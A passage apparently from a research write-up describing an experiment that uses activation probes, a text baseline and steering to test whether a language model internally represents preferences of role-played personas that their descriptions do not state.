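The experimenter could test an inferred preference with the two Ruths from earlier. One paid a claim on a forged survey, and the other refused a claim over a missing signature. The first Ruth should like proofs more than the second does, though neither description mentions proofs.

The experimenter puts each description before the same hundred proofs and records the probe's score at the end of each message. She repeats this with poems, contracts and requests for advice, and with the description of the third Ruth, who only moved office. A text baseline should score the same messages, to check whether the probe's scores might differ only because a forged survey and a proof have related meanings. If the probe's scores for proofs differ between the Ruths in the predicted direction and the baseline's do not, the model's activations contain a preference that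 the descriptions don't state.

The experimenter then needs to compare the scores with the choices. If the first Ruth chooses more proofs but the probe shows no difference, the experimenter should fit a new probe to Ruth's own choices before concluding that she has no internal preference. The sadist on Qwen had one that the Assistant's probe missed. If the probe shows a difference but the choices don't, the model may represent what Ruth would like without acting on it. In that case, on a model like Gemma, the experimenter can use steering to measure how large a push it takes to change Ruth's choice between a proof and a poem, and compare it with the push from her description. A description that moves the activations by a tenth of the necessary amount would barely change her choices.
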